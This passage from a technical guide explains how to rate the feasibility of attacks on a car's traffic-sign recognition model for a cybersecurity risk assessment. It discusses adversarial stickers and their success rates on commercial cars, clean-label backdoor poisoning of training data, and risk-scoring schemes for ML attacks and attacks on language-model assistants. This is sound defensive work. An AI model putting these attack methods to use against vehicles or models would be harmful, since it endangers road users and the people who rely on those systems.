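If no sticker transfers, the rating still doesn't have to rise to 22, because the attacker may be able to read the weights from a spare unit. The third column assumes that the glitch works on this chip and that the whole job fits into a month. If the job takes two months, the automotive table gives 28 (very low feasibility), but the finer time steps of Common Criteria give 18, which is still medium. A carmaker that wants to keep a rating of 22 has to show that the chip resists the glitch.

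The sum in the second column also depends on the ratings for time and equipment. If the work takes 31 days, the sum rises to 24 (low), or to 14 (medium) with the Common Criteria steps. The experience of Hamon and Junklewitz suggests that a first attacker may need more than a month. If the graphics processor counts as specialised equipment, the sum is 15. Unless she has a log or an invoice to settle these points, the engineer should keep the high grade and record which levels it depends on. All three columns describe a first attacker, and someone who only has to print a finished, tested pattern scores 1.

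### Tests of transfer on commercial cars

The evidence on transfer to real cars is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system. It reported that altered speed limit signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the car in real driving. If that result held for today's cars, an attacker would need only public information.

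The results of Wang and colleagues' larger test, in which 28 of 30 combinations failed, are more useful when grouped by target. The four cars recognised stop signs, speed limit signs or both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The team tried six stickers on each pair, made with three methods and two substitute models. Two of the six worked on every pass on one car's stop sign, and none worked on the other four pairs.

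An attacker would try all six stickers on a test car and use one that works, so the public-substitute column is the right one for the vulnerable stop sign, with a few extra days for testing. For the other four pairs, these six stickers don't support an 11-point rating, but they don't rule it out either. Each sticker had only three passes, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour, so their cameras had far longer to detect the sign than they would in normal traffic.

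The cars' memory for signs explains only part of these failures. Wang and colleagues found it in three of the four cars, including the one with vulnerable stop-sign detection. None of the six stickers worked on the car without it. The commercial models may differ more from the public substitutes than the researchers' own models do. Full knowledge of the model would not guarantee success. When Wang and colleagues allowed for sign memory in their calculations, the success rates of some earlier attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The engineer therefore has to test the guarded-weights path as well before she reports its score as the effort a working attack needs.

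How well a pattern transfers to other detectors also depends on the method used to make it. The DiffSign paper compares its method with an older one, SIB, on eight sign detectors in simulation. SIB's patterns succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector they were computed for and between 0.5% and 20.4% on the other seven. DiffSign's patterns succeeded 82.2% of the time on their own detector and between 42% and 100% on the others. Two commercial cars then drove past DiffSign posters ten times in each setting and displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of the passes. The patterns came from a public detector, so the test supports rating the knowledge needed for this attack as "public".

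That result applies to signs that aren't there and can't be carried over to hiding a stop sign. A false speed limit may cause sudden braking on a motorway, while a hidden stop sign sends the car into a junction, so the two attacks belong to separate damage scenarios and need separate ratings.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of traffic signs. The researchers photographed printed signs from different distances and angles, and the attack succeeded in close to 80% of cases when they had full knowledge of the model. Only some of the effect carried over to other models. The signs were on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones, and the target was a research model, so the test is weak evidence about any particular car.

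| Test | Attack | Result | What it means for the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Altered speed limit signs, black-box | Fooled a commercial system consistently | Knowledge: public, for that system in 2019 |
| Wang and colleagues | Hiding stickers from public substitutes | Worked on one of five car-and-sign pairs | Knowledge: public for that pair, open for the other four. Expertise: expert, because the team had to rebuild the methods |
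| DiffSign | False signs from a public substitute | 97% on two cars | Knowledge: public. Window: easy, because the attacker need not touch a sign |
| *The Outline of Deception* | Edge patches on a research model | Close to 80% white-box, less on other models | Supports no level for a commercial car |

The DiffSign team also plans to publish its code and all its patterns. If it does, the expertise required for the attack may fall from expert to proficient, which would lower a score of 11 to 8.

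The engineer can test her own unit in the same way. She collects the public detectors and published methods that an attacker would find, computes a sticker with each combination, and drives past a real sign with each sticker. She should include the newest methods, because the older ones overfit to their substitute models. If any sticker works, she uses the public-substitute column. If none works, she can move to the next easiest path, but she has to record which methods and models she tried, since a colleague may later find one she missed.

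### Rating a poisoning attack

A poisoning attack on the sign model takes almost no effort to trigger, for example with the yellow post-it. Nearly all the effort goes into getting access to the training data, and how hard that is depends on where the data come from.

Berghoff and colleagues distinguish between developers who collect their own data and those who use an existing data set. Collecting data gives developers more control and can make attacks much harder, though they still have to check the people and programs that label the images. With an existing set, cryptographic protection can show that nobody changed the data in transit, but not that the data were sound beforehand. Existing sets also contain innocent mistakes, and Berghoff and colleagues cite figures of up to 30% wrong labels. Even at 1%, a set of 100,000 images would have 1,000 wrong labels, so a reviewer could easily mistake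 50 malicious labels for innocent errors.

The table rates the same poisoning attack through three routes, again with illustrative levels.

| Factor | Public image set | Labelling contractor | Carmaker's own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | restricted: 3 | confidential: 7 |
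| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | moderate: 4 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| **Sum** | **11 (high)** | **17 (medium)** | **27 (very low)** |

The contractor column describes an outsider who has to get into the contractor's systems. A labeller who works there already has access, so the window of opportunity is unlimited and the sum falls to 13, which rates as high feasibility. The grade can therefore depend on whether the carmaker counts such insiders as attackers in scope, and the engineer has to state that choice next to the score.

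The rater has to make a similar decision about elapsed time. An attacker who has planted the images may have to wait a year for the next version of the model. Counting the wait raises the time score from 4 to 19, which gives even the public route a sum of 26, or very low feasibility. But waiting takes no skill or effort, and the attacker can do other things in the meantime. It is safer to score only the working time and note the delay separately.

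A poisoning attacker also can't test the finished model before it ships. He can train a copy on similar data, but the developer may filter the images, mix in other data or train in a different way. The five factors don't cover this uncertainty. The carmaker can reduce its own uncertainty with a trial. A colleague sends marked, harmless images through each route, and the engineer counts how many reach the training set, which supports the level for window of opportunity. She then trains test models with increasing numbers of altered images to estimate how many the attacker would have to get past the checks.

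The same questions apply to models that the developer did not train from scratch. Berghoff and colleagues point out that a pre-trained network, which the developer takes from elsewhere and adapts, can pose a threat if somebody has modified it or trained it maliciously. An attacker who publishes such a network does not need access to the carmaker's images, so this route needs its own column, where the window of opportunity depends on how the carmaker chooses and checks the networks it downloads.

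### How published ratings compare

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, carried out a TARA for camera-based perception in automated cars. For each threat, they gave a feasibility grade and a phrase of reasoning. These are four of their ratings:

| Threat | Feasibility | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker places a crafted object in the scene | Medium | "physical access" |
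| Sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road | Medium | "needs physical proximity" |
| Attacker uploads manipulated images into the training data | High | "easy injection" |
| Attacker introduces an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low | "detectable if monitored" |

They do not score the five factors, so another engineer cannot check the sums. They justify the two medium ratings only by window of opportunity, which cannot produce a medium rating alone on the automotive table. A medium rating for the sticker would need points from other factors, such as specialised equipment or guarded weights. "Detectable if monitored" describes a defence that the car may not have, so it should lower the feasibility only if somebody has checked that the monitoring works.

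The high rating for poisoning fits a developer who trains on images that anyone can upload. For a carmaker that trains on its own recordings, the illustrative score is 27, at the other end of the scale. Pavlitska and colleagues left the training pipeline out of their detailed analysis because they did not consider it directly affected by the limitations of neural networks, but the controls on that pipeline largely determine how easily an attacker can inject poisoned data.

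They acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels subjectively, using their own judgement without incident data or a panel of experts. They intended to find the areas that deserve closer study, and a single phrase may be enough for that. All three attacks that exploit a lack of robustness (the crafted object, the sticker and the poisoned data) received a high risk level, so a different feasibility grade might not have changed the conclusions. A carmaker deciding whether to protect the labelling process or test stickers needs more detail.

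Pavlitska and colleagues report that Ghosh and colleagues (2023) applied a TARA to the perception of automated vehicles, with adversarial attacks on traffic signs as one scenario. They also report that Grosse and Alahi measured the exposure and severity of attacks but did not carry out a complete TARA. Exposure does not measure the attacker's effort, so a carmaker can't copy those results directly into a feasibility column. In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Grosse and Alahi call for more realistic security evaluations and more research on training-time attacks, transferability and whole systems. The illustrative scores above depend most on these points.

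*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a report from the University of California transport research institute UC ITS, claims to be the first quantitative risk assessment of physical adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles. It argues that a highly successful attack can still pose little risk in daily life if it is conspicuous, expensive or awkward to set up. An attack-potential rating covers much of this, because conspicuous equipment shortens the window of opportunity and expensive equipment is rated under a separate factor. But the report also treats these obstacles as deterrents, and a rating of effort does not measure how far they discourage attackers.

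### Attacks that leave the model alone

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also unscrew the sign. A layman can do that in minutes with a spanner, so the attack scores 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Hamon and Junklewitz similarly note that an attacker might get the same effect as their own attack by altering a sign at random. If so, the engineer could argue that the sticker adds nothing to the risk and needs no further study.

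Breier and Hou's path dominance, the rule that put the open debug port ahead of the voltage glitch, gives this argument a precise form. Let v(P) be the levels that attack path P needs on the five factors, and let C(P) be the set of damage scenarios it can cause. Path P′ dominates path P if

C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) on every factor.

Only the order of the levels counts, so the result doesn't depend on which points table the engineer prefers. Unscrewing the sign needs less time and expertise than the sticker, and no more of anything else. The second condition therefore holds. The first one needs more care:

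| Consequence | Sticker that hides the sign | Removing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted car drives through the junction | Yes | Yes |
| A driver who supervises the car can still see the sign | Yes | No |
| Drivers of other cars miss the stop | No | Yes |
| Only one make of car fails | Yes | No |
| The car reads the sign as a speed limit | With a different sticker | No |

If the damage scenario is a collision at the junction, the sticker is dominated, because removing the sign can cause any collision that the sticker can. Removing the sign may also do more harm, because human drivers lose it too. The sticker is no longer dominated if the carmaker also counts damage to its own reputation, which ISO/SAE 21434 allows. People will blame the carmaker when one make of car repeatedly ignores a sign that everyone else can see, but they will blame whoever took the sign when it is missing. A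 sticker that makes the car read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 isn't dominated either, because removing the sign doesn't make the car speed up.

Dominance can also fail when one attack path is easier on some factors and harder on others. A DiffSign patch makes a car detect a false sign, but a counterfeit road sign would do the same without machine learning, and it is easier to use against a single passing car. The counterfeit is harder to leave up for weeks, because people recognise it as a sign and somebody may take it down. In the DiffSign team's survey, 90% of participants recognised a genuine sign, but only 21% took a DiffSign image for one. An attacker who needs the false sign to stay up may therefore need a wider window of opportunity with the counterfeit than with the patch, in which case neither path dominates the other.

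An engineer who finds that the sticker is dominated by removing the sign may skip tests of the sticker for that scenario, but she can't lower the scenario's rating. If she uses the highest feasibility among all paths, as ISO/SAE 21434 suggests, "the car misses a stop sign" gets a high feasibility rating because removing the sign is easy. The objection that attackers could just take the sign down is therefore a reason to look for a defence that works against both attacks. The car could compare what the camera sees with a map of known stop signs, or slow down at any junction where it can't see crossing traffic.

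Breier and Hou call dominance remediable if a control within the product can remove the easier path or make it harder, and inherent otherwise. They give the example of a fault attack that can only force a control unit to restart, where the dominance is inherent. An attacker with that access can block the unit just as well by flooding its network, and the carmaker cannot prevent this because it follows from how the network works. The dominance of removing a sign is at least partly remediable because of the map, even though the carmaker doesn't control the road. Once the map is in place, the engineer has to rate the remaining paths again, including stickers that produce a false sign and attacks on the map.

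Under a strict reading of ISO/SAE 21434, the missing sign might not belong in the TARA. A threat scenario describes how somebody compromises a security property of an asset, and a model that reports no sign where there is none has worked correctly. The hazard then falls under ISO 21448, which covers safety problems that arise without a fault in the system. If the security team drops the sticker attack because removing the sign is easier, and the safety team has never considered missing signs, nobody addresses the hazard at the junction. The engineer should record as a cybersecurity claim that removing the sign is easier, and name the safety analysis that covers missing signs.

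## Deciding whether to use a scheme made for machine learning

The five factors gave usable ratings for stickers and poisoned data, but the engineer had to decide how to account for facts that the automotive table does not list. These include the share of the training data an attacker must alter and the chance that a sticker computed on a substitute model works on the real one. Researchers have built schemes that include such facts explicitly, and an engineer can switch to one of them or keep the general table.

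Switching to a scheme made for machine learning makes it harder to compare attacks on the model with other attacks on the system. With a general table, an analyst can rate a voltage glitch, access through an open debug port and the removal of a stop sign alongside an adversarial sticker on the sign. A scheme that lists only attacks on models leaves out the first three, although one of them may be the easiest way to cause the damage.

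### Measuring one attack without merging the results

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, describe a Risk Measurement Framework based on ISO/IEC 27004, a standard for measuring information security. When a tester attacks a model, the framework records the steps, time and computing resources used, and the resulting fall in accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score.

They tried the framework on a small classifier for German road signs. The attack altered half of the training images so that the trained model would assign any sign carrying a certain trigger to one chosen class. The altered images kept their correct labels (a clean-label attack), so a reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong.

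| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack steps | 21 (10 for knowledge, 6 for the goal, 5 for the choice of target) |
| Time | 1,037 seconds |
| Computing resources | 9% of the processor, 8.1 GB of graphics memory |
| Accuracy | 0.94 before the attack, 0.06 after |

Each effort figure may misstate the work an attacker has to do. A step can be as small as choosing a trigger or as large as training a substitute classifier, so 21 steps of one attack may be less work than ten of another. The 1,037 seconds include training the attacked model, which the developer, not the attacker, does in a real poisoning attack. The graphics card in the test computer has 8 GB of memory, and common machine learning software reserves nearly all the memory available, so the 8.1 GB may reflect the card's capacity rather than the memory the attack needs.

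The framework's effort figures also leave out access, so they would be the same for an attack on public training data and one on private data. In a training set of 100,000 images, this attacker has to alter 50,000. Suppose a proficient person does the work within a day on a home computer. If the carmaker trains on a public image set that anyone can edit, the attack scores 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4 on the automotive table, which is high feasibility. If the carmaker trains on its own recordings, so that the attack needs confidential knowledge and access is difficult, the score is 0 + 3 + 7 + 10 + 0 = 20, which is low feasibility.

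The damage value is harder to follow. Schröder and Breier report 4.62 and say that they inverted the metrics after the attack and added them up. Their metrics after the attack are 0.06 for accuracy, 0.02 for precision, 0.02 for recall and 0.01 for F1, so the sum should be

0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89.

Four inverted metrics between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4, so 4.62 must include something missing from the explanation. The value for the clean data is also given as 0.1, but the same calculation gives 0.22. Adding the metrics is questionable anyway, because all four fall for the same reason and the sum counts one failure four times. An engineer can report the fall in accuracy instead.

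Schröder and Breier concluded that they could not reduce the attacker's effort to one value, because seconds, megabytes and steps have no common unit. Points tables combine such quantities only by convention. A middle way is to compare attacks using Breier and Hou's path dominance, which needs no sum and also works on the framework's figures. An attack that needs fewer steps, less time, less memory and a smaller share of the training data is easier under any reasonable weighting.

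Schröder and Breier measured only one attack, so they had nothing to compare it with. They still rated the risk critical on a scale from the standards institute ETSI, which means the owner should reduce it as fast as possible. Their classifier had no defences, so this rating is a worst case. The framework's lasting use is as a form for recording tests, with a line added for the access the tester was given.

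### Scoring attacks from a questionnaire and published results

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is designed for people who know their own system but have never studied attacks on models. The system's owner picks one type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about the system, how easily that attacker could interfere with it, and how bad various failures would be. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system. The scheme converts the answers to numbers from 0 to 1 and works through a fixed list of attacks.

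For each attack, it multiplies the scores of all the feasibility factors that the attack needs:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

Examples of factors are the ability to alter training data and the amount of feedback the attacker gets from the running model. The scheme calculates F separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, takes logarithms and rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1 across the list. It then multiplies the rescaled value by a success rate from published research, which gives a likelihood L for each version. The final score is

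S = 10 × [1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)] × I,

with a maximum of 10, where I stands for the impact.

Shapira and colleagues say that I rises with the number and severity of the impacts. But their formula for I appears to be a product of terms of the form 1 − severity, which falls as severity rises. Anyone who rebuilds the calculation should resolve this discrepancy first.

Multiplying has an advantage over adding because a single demand that the attacker cannot meet makes F zero, so nobody has to remove the path by hand. But the product depends on how finely the designers divide up an attack. Splitting one factor into two makes the attack look harder, although nothing about it has changed. With every factor at 0.8, F is 0.51 for an attack with three factors and 0.26 for one with six.

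The rescaling causes a bigger problem. Suppose three attacks have F values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. They are equally spaced on the logarithmic scale, so their rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the owner adds a control that makes each attack ten times less feasible, the F values fall to 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, and the rescaled scores stay the same. If the list also contains an impossible attack, the other scores do fall somewhat, but the easiest attack still gets 1. The scores therefore rank attacks on one system, but they are a poor way to compare two systems, or the same system before and after a change.

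The success rates come from a dataset that Shapira and colleagues compiled from publications since 2010, using a language model to extract the details. They checked 50 records by hand and scored the average accuracy at 0.8. If no record matches the owner's system, the scheme relaxes the matching criteria step by step and gives looser matches less weight.

Published success rates are a risky source for the sign-recognition unit, because the sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tried worked far less often on commercial cars. Suppose the sticker attack has a rescaled feasibility of 0.8 for the physical version and 0.2 for the digital one, the digital version succeeds 90% of the time, and I is 0.9. The score is 4.7 if the physical version succeeds at the average published rate of 51.6%, but 2.0 if it succeeds at the 6.67% rate measured on cars.

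The owner's answers to the questionnaire matter just as much. The scheme sets the score of every white-box attack to zero if the owner answers that the attacker can see only the model's decisions. A carmaker would probably give that answer for a driver who watches the dashboard, but an attacker could also reach the model through the chip in a spare unit. The answers have to cover hardware attacks too, so they may need input from someone who knows the chip as well as from the person who knows the model.

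Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems, including an email malware filter, a controller for satellite beams and a model that ranks product reviews, but no vehicles. The developers of each system agreed with the top five attacks FRAME listed for it. Three specialists in attacks on models gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10, and the accuracy of the individual attack scores an average of 9.2.

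This is weaker support than it looks. The developers had supplied the answers about impact, so the rankings partly reflected their own opinions. The specialists rated each list after reading it, and agreeing with a plausible list is much easier than arriving at the same one independently. A stricter test would have them rank the attacks before seeing the output. The specialists did find that the questionnaire omits how many queries an attacker can send before somebody notices.

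Shapira and colleagues also rescore attacks after adversarial retraining, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples. They multiply the old score by the success rate that remains. For the review-ranking model, a rate of 30% cut the highest score from 5.984 to 1.795. But the old score already includes the old success rate, so this counts success twice. Suppose an attack has a score of 6.0, one version and a success rate of 75%. If retraining leaves the rate at 75%, the calculation still lowers the score to 4.5. Replacing the old rate with the new one avoids this. With a new rate of 30%, the score becomes 6.0 × 0.30/0.75 = 2.4, instead of the 1.8 that their method gives.

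### Weights from experts and probabilities from attack trees

Two older schemes address problems that any points table has. One problem is how to set the points. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) gave eight experts a questionnaire of paired comparisons, such as whether access to sensor data or to a substitute data set is harder for an attacker to get, and by how much. They used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns the answers into weights and checks whether each expert's answers are consistent.

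For example, if an expert says that the model file is three times as hard to obtain as the training data, and the training data twice as hard as a substitute data set, then the model file should be six times as hard to obtain as the substitute set. The weights are 6/9 for the model file, 2/9 for the training data and 1/9 for the substitute set. If she says instead that the model file is only twice as hard to obtain as the substitute set, her answers are inconsistent, and under this method she has to reconsider them.

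This improves on choosing points by feel, because the answers give the distance between two levels as well as their order. Agreement among the eight experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong. The experts ranked the model file highest for difficulty, and substitute data and sensor data near the bottom. Black-box evasion and model stealing scored as the most severe attacks, and poisoning scored low because the attacker must be able to write to the training set.

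The final score is a weighted average that mixes what the attacker needs with impact and success rate, so it cannot go into the feasibility column of a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Nobody compared the weights with the effort that real attacks took, and agreement among eight experts doesn't show that they are right. The low score for poisoning should therefore not reassure a developer who trains on public images.

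Yamaguchi (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, combines measured error rates with ordinary security steps. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. In this version, each scenario contains a list of methods for computing adversarial examples and a list of conventional steps, such as getting information about the model and sticking something on a sign. The scenario's "attack probability" is

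P(scenario) = max(e × q) × p₁ × p₂ × …,

where e is the error rate that a method caused in a test, q is a number for how easy the method is to use, and the p values are probabilities for the conventional steps. The tree then adds up the scenarios, each with a weight for how often attackers would choose it.

Only e comes from a measurement. In the experiments, q was 0.9 for methods in a public toolkit and 0.7 for the rest, the p values lay between 0.01 and 0.1, and white-box attacks had a weight of 0.1. As an invented example within those ranges, a white-box sticker with e = 0.6, q = 0.7 and conventional steps at 0.01 and 0.1 contributes

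0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000042.

If the engineer changes her guess about access to the model from 0.01 to 0.1, the result becomes ten times as large. Raising the attack's success rate in the laboratory to 100% would increase the result by only two thirds. The result for the road sign classifier in the experiments, 5.39 × 10⁻⁵, therefore depends mostly on assumptions and should not be used as a probability in a safety calculation.

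The tree is more useful for comparing defences while the assumptions stay fixed. On a clothing classifier, limiting queries cut the result from 1.05 × 10⁻³ to 2.79 × 10⁻⁵, but adversarial training on its own raised it to 1.58 × 10⁻³. Adversarial training stopped the white-box attacks and most of the attacks through substitute models, but one query-based method, already the easiest route, worked better than before. Testing only white-box attacks would therefore have shown an improvement.

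The tree also gives the smallest number of queries that a black-box attack needs, which was 215 for the road sign classifier. At two minutes per drive-past, that takes about seven hours. The engineer can use this figure directly for elapsed time in the automotive table once she has repeated the measurement on her own unit.

### When effort carries the name of likelihood

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, adapted the automotive TARA to assistants that run on Google's Gemini language models and can read a user's email or control devices at home. They score six factors from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest). Five are the familiar ones, and the sixth is how much the victim has to do for the attack to work. They call the average of the six the "likelihood".

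| Average | Equivalent sum of the six scores | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 0–3 | Very unlikely |
| 0.6 to below 1.2 | 4–7 | Unlikely |
| 1.2 to below 1.8 | 8–10 | Moderately likely |
| 1.8 to below 2.4 | 11–14 | Likely |
| 2.4 to 3.0 | 15–18 | Very likely |

The scheme averages six scores, which ranks attacks exactly as their sum would, so it is another points table with equal steps on every factor. A proficient attacker with a laptop who needs less than a day, unlimited access, the victim's email address and one everyday action by the victim scores 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 15. The average is 2.5, which is graded very likely. Nassi and colleagues combined these grades with impact for 14 threats. They state that 73% posed a high to critical risk, but their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%.

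"Likelihood" is the wrong word for this average because no factor covers motive. "Attack probability" was wrong for the classes of Henniger and colleagues for the same reason. Switching on a stranger's lights and stealing his emails are both rated very likely, though far more people can profit from the emails. Five of the six factors describe effort. The sixth partly indicates the chance of success, since an attack that depends on an unusual action by the victim will fail more often. Nassi and colleagues also use "practicality" in the heading of their scoring rules, which fits much better, as does "attack feasibility", the term in the standard they adapted.

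The grade "unlikely" is based on a judgement of what an attack would need, not on recorded attacks, though a manager may take it to mean that few attacks will occur. Nassi and colleagues rate the threats as unlikely once a set of proposed defences is in place. They judge that an attacker would then need an expert, a cluster of graphics processors, the details of the defences and several months, which gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 7 and an average of 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2. If a single rented graphics server were enough, the sum would be 8, the grade would become moderately likely, and six threats would move from medium to high risk.

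The same defended assistant looks much safer on the automotive table. With up to six months, an expert, strictly confidential knowledge, unlimited access and specialised equipment, the score is 17 + 6 + 11 + 0 + 4 = 38, far into the very low feasibility band. The difference comes from the scoring. The machine learning scheme averages factors scored in equal steps, so unlimited access and the victim's everyday action offset most of the obstacles.

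Other work on language models uses the word "likelihood" in similar ways. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, derives likelihood from the attacker's capability and multiplies it by impact. One criterion is how well the attacker must understand the organisation's rules, such as the logic of clinical decisions, which belongs under knowledge of the target in the general table. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) instead applies the OWASP risk rating and CVSS to threats against language-model systems. It assumes that each system has the weakness in question, so its scores leave out the work of finding the weakness, which is often most of the effort.

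### What standards bodies supply

The schemes above borrow general parts from standards bodies: a measurement process from ISO/IEC, risk classes from ETSI, a risk rating from OWASP and the structure of a TARA from ISO/SAE. These parts include no points for attacks on a model, so the schemes' designers chose their own. NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides a common vocabulary, but Shapira and colleagues point out that system owners must still decide which risks come first.

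Breier and Hou describe two newer documents for vehicles. One is ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which they list as under publication in October 2026. It introduces targeted attack feasibility, the grade that a component should reach once its controls are in place. A carmaker could set "low" as the target for theft of the model's parameters. The follower's voltage glitch scores 8, so the supplier would have to add controls that raise the score by at least 12 points. The document also develops the cybersecurity assurance levels of ISO/SAE 21434, which set how rigorously engineers must work. In that standard's example, the level depends only on impact and attack vector, so an attack that needs physical access never calls for more than the second of four levels.

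SAE J3101-4, published in 2026, covers hardware attacks and gives carmakers and suppliers a common way to describe the protection they require. It is relevant to machine learning models because, as Breier and Hou note, an attacker can sometimes recover a model's parameters from a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, which provides another way to mount a white-box attack on the sign-recognition unit.

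### Which scheme to use

| Scheme | What goes in | How it combines | What comes out | How people tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive attack potential | Five effort factors | Adds points | Feasibility grade | Use in industry, with complaints about consistency |
| Schröder and Breier | Steps, time, computing, fall in accuracy | Keeps effort figures apart | Four values | One attack on one classifier |
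| Shapira and colleagues | Questionnaire, published success rates | Multiplies, then rescales | Ranked list, scores 0–10 | Six systems, raters saw the output first |
| Bitton and colleagues | Attacker's needs, impact, success | Weighted average, weights from paired comparisons | Severity score | Agreement of eight experts |
| Yamaguchi | Measured error rates, assumed frequencies | Multiplies along a tree | "Attack probability", fewest queries | Three image classifiers |
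| Nassi and colleagues | Five effort factors, victim's action | Average | "Likelihood" grade | 14 threats to one family of assistants |

For a TARA, the five general factors are the better choice, because the result must be comparable with the ratings for the glitch, the debug port and the missing sign, and a customer or approval authority will know the scale. The schemes for machine learning can still provide evidence for the ratings. A test record in the style of Schröder and Breier supports the time and equipment ratings, and a query count supports the rating for window of opportunity or elapsed time.

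FRAME suits a team that has a deployed model but no one who knows how people attack models. Its list of attacks is a good way to choose which ones to test. The team should then rate those attacks on the general table, using success rates from its own system, and add attacks that don't target the model.

A company that wants its own points table can use the paired comparisons of Bitton and colleagues, limited to questions about effort. Attack trees help a developer choose between defences if she uses the same assumed numbers for every option and checks whether the ranking of the options stays the same when each number changes tenfold.

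For an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, the rating should include the victim's action. An engineer can record it beside the five factors without changing their points, since the automotive bands don't allow for a sixth factor. If she uses the average used by Nassi and colleagues instead, she should call it feasibility and report the six scores with it.

Two schemes may give the same attack different ratings. The difference usually comes from a single fact that only one scheme includes, such as access to half the training data. The engineer should find that fact and rate it under the factor where it belongs, because averaging the two results would hide the reason for the difference.

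## Measuring success rate and attacker effort together

A Common Criteria rating treats an attack as either working or not. This suits the voltage glitch, since an attacker who has copied the model's parameters once doesn't need to copy them again. It suits a sticker on a sign less well, because the camera may misread the sign on one pass and read it correctly on the next nine.

Suppose an expert can make either of two stickers within a month, using public information, easy access and standard equipment. Both score 11 on the automotive table, a high feasibility rating, but one hides a road sign from the car's recognition model on 2% of drives past it and the other on 90%. Reporting only the score leaves out that difference, while reporting only the success rate leaves out whether the attacker needed the carmaker's confidential model weights. Laboratories that try to fool fingerprint and face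 readers already measure both success rate and effort, and teams that attack the safeguards of language models have started to.

### Spoofing fingerprint and face readers

People try to fool face and fingerprint readers with photographs, masks and copied fingerprints. Specialists call this a presentation attack because the attacker presents something to the sensor. A sticker on a stop sign is similar because it changes what the camera records without altering the electronics.

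Testers use several error rates. They calculate the rates for spoofs separately for each species, a group of spoofs made by the same method that differ only in the person they copy.

| Rate | What testers present | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate (FAR) | Other people's own faces or fingers | Acceptances as the owner |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Spoofs of one species | Spoofs that the detector takes for a live person |
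| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Spoofs of one species | Acceptances as the owner by the whole system |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine people | People whom the detector takes for spoofs |

*Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) defines APCER and BPCER as in ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing spoof detection. The FAR covers only impostors who make no effort, so a biometric reader with an excellent FAR may still accept a photograph. Similarly, a sign-recognition model's ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of its resistance to stickers. The IAPAR is closest to what matters to an attacker, because a spoof has to get past the detector and also resemble the owner.

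A reader that rejects everyone has an IAPAR of zero. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a supplier's glossary, points out that a system tuned to let fewer attacks through also rejects more genuine users, so testers have to report both kinds of error. Likewise, an engineer who adds a sticker detector to the sign-recognition unit should report how many genuine signs it discards.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only principles for testing and reporting, and excludes the security of the overall system (ISO/IEC, 2023). VU Security adds that the standard defines no levels, although suppliers often advertise "ISO Level 2". Those levels come from the test programme of iBeta, a laboratory. The standard's abbreviations, as listed on the Czech site nlfnorm.cz, include the IAPAR "at the given attack potential", which combines success rate with attacker effort and lets a laboratory report cheap and elaborate spoofs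 separately.

ISO/IEC 19989 is a companion standard for evaluators who work under the Common Criteria. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2020) adds security requirements for biometric systems and extra tasks for the evaluator. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2020) describes how to evaluate spoof detection. A draft from ISO/IEC, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, will replace Part 3.

### Acceptance limits by level of effort

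The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that certifies devices for signing in without a password. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts spoofs into three levels:

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Getting the victim's features | Example for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Immediate or easy | Printed photo from social media |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Moderate | Paper mask |
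| C | More than a week | Expert or several | Specialised or bespoke | Difficult | Silicone mask |

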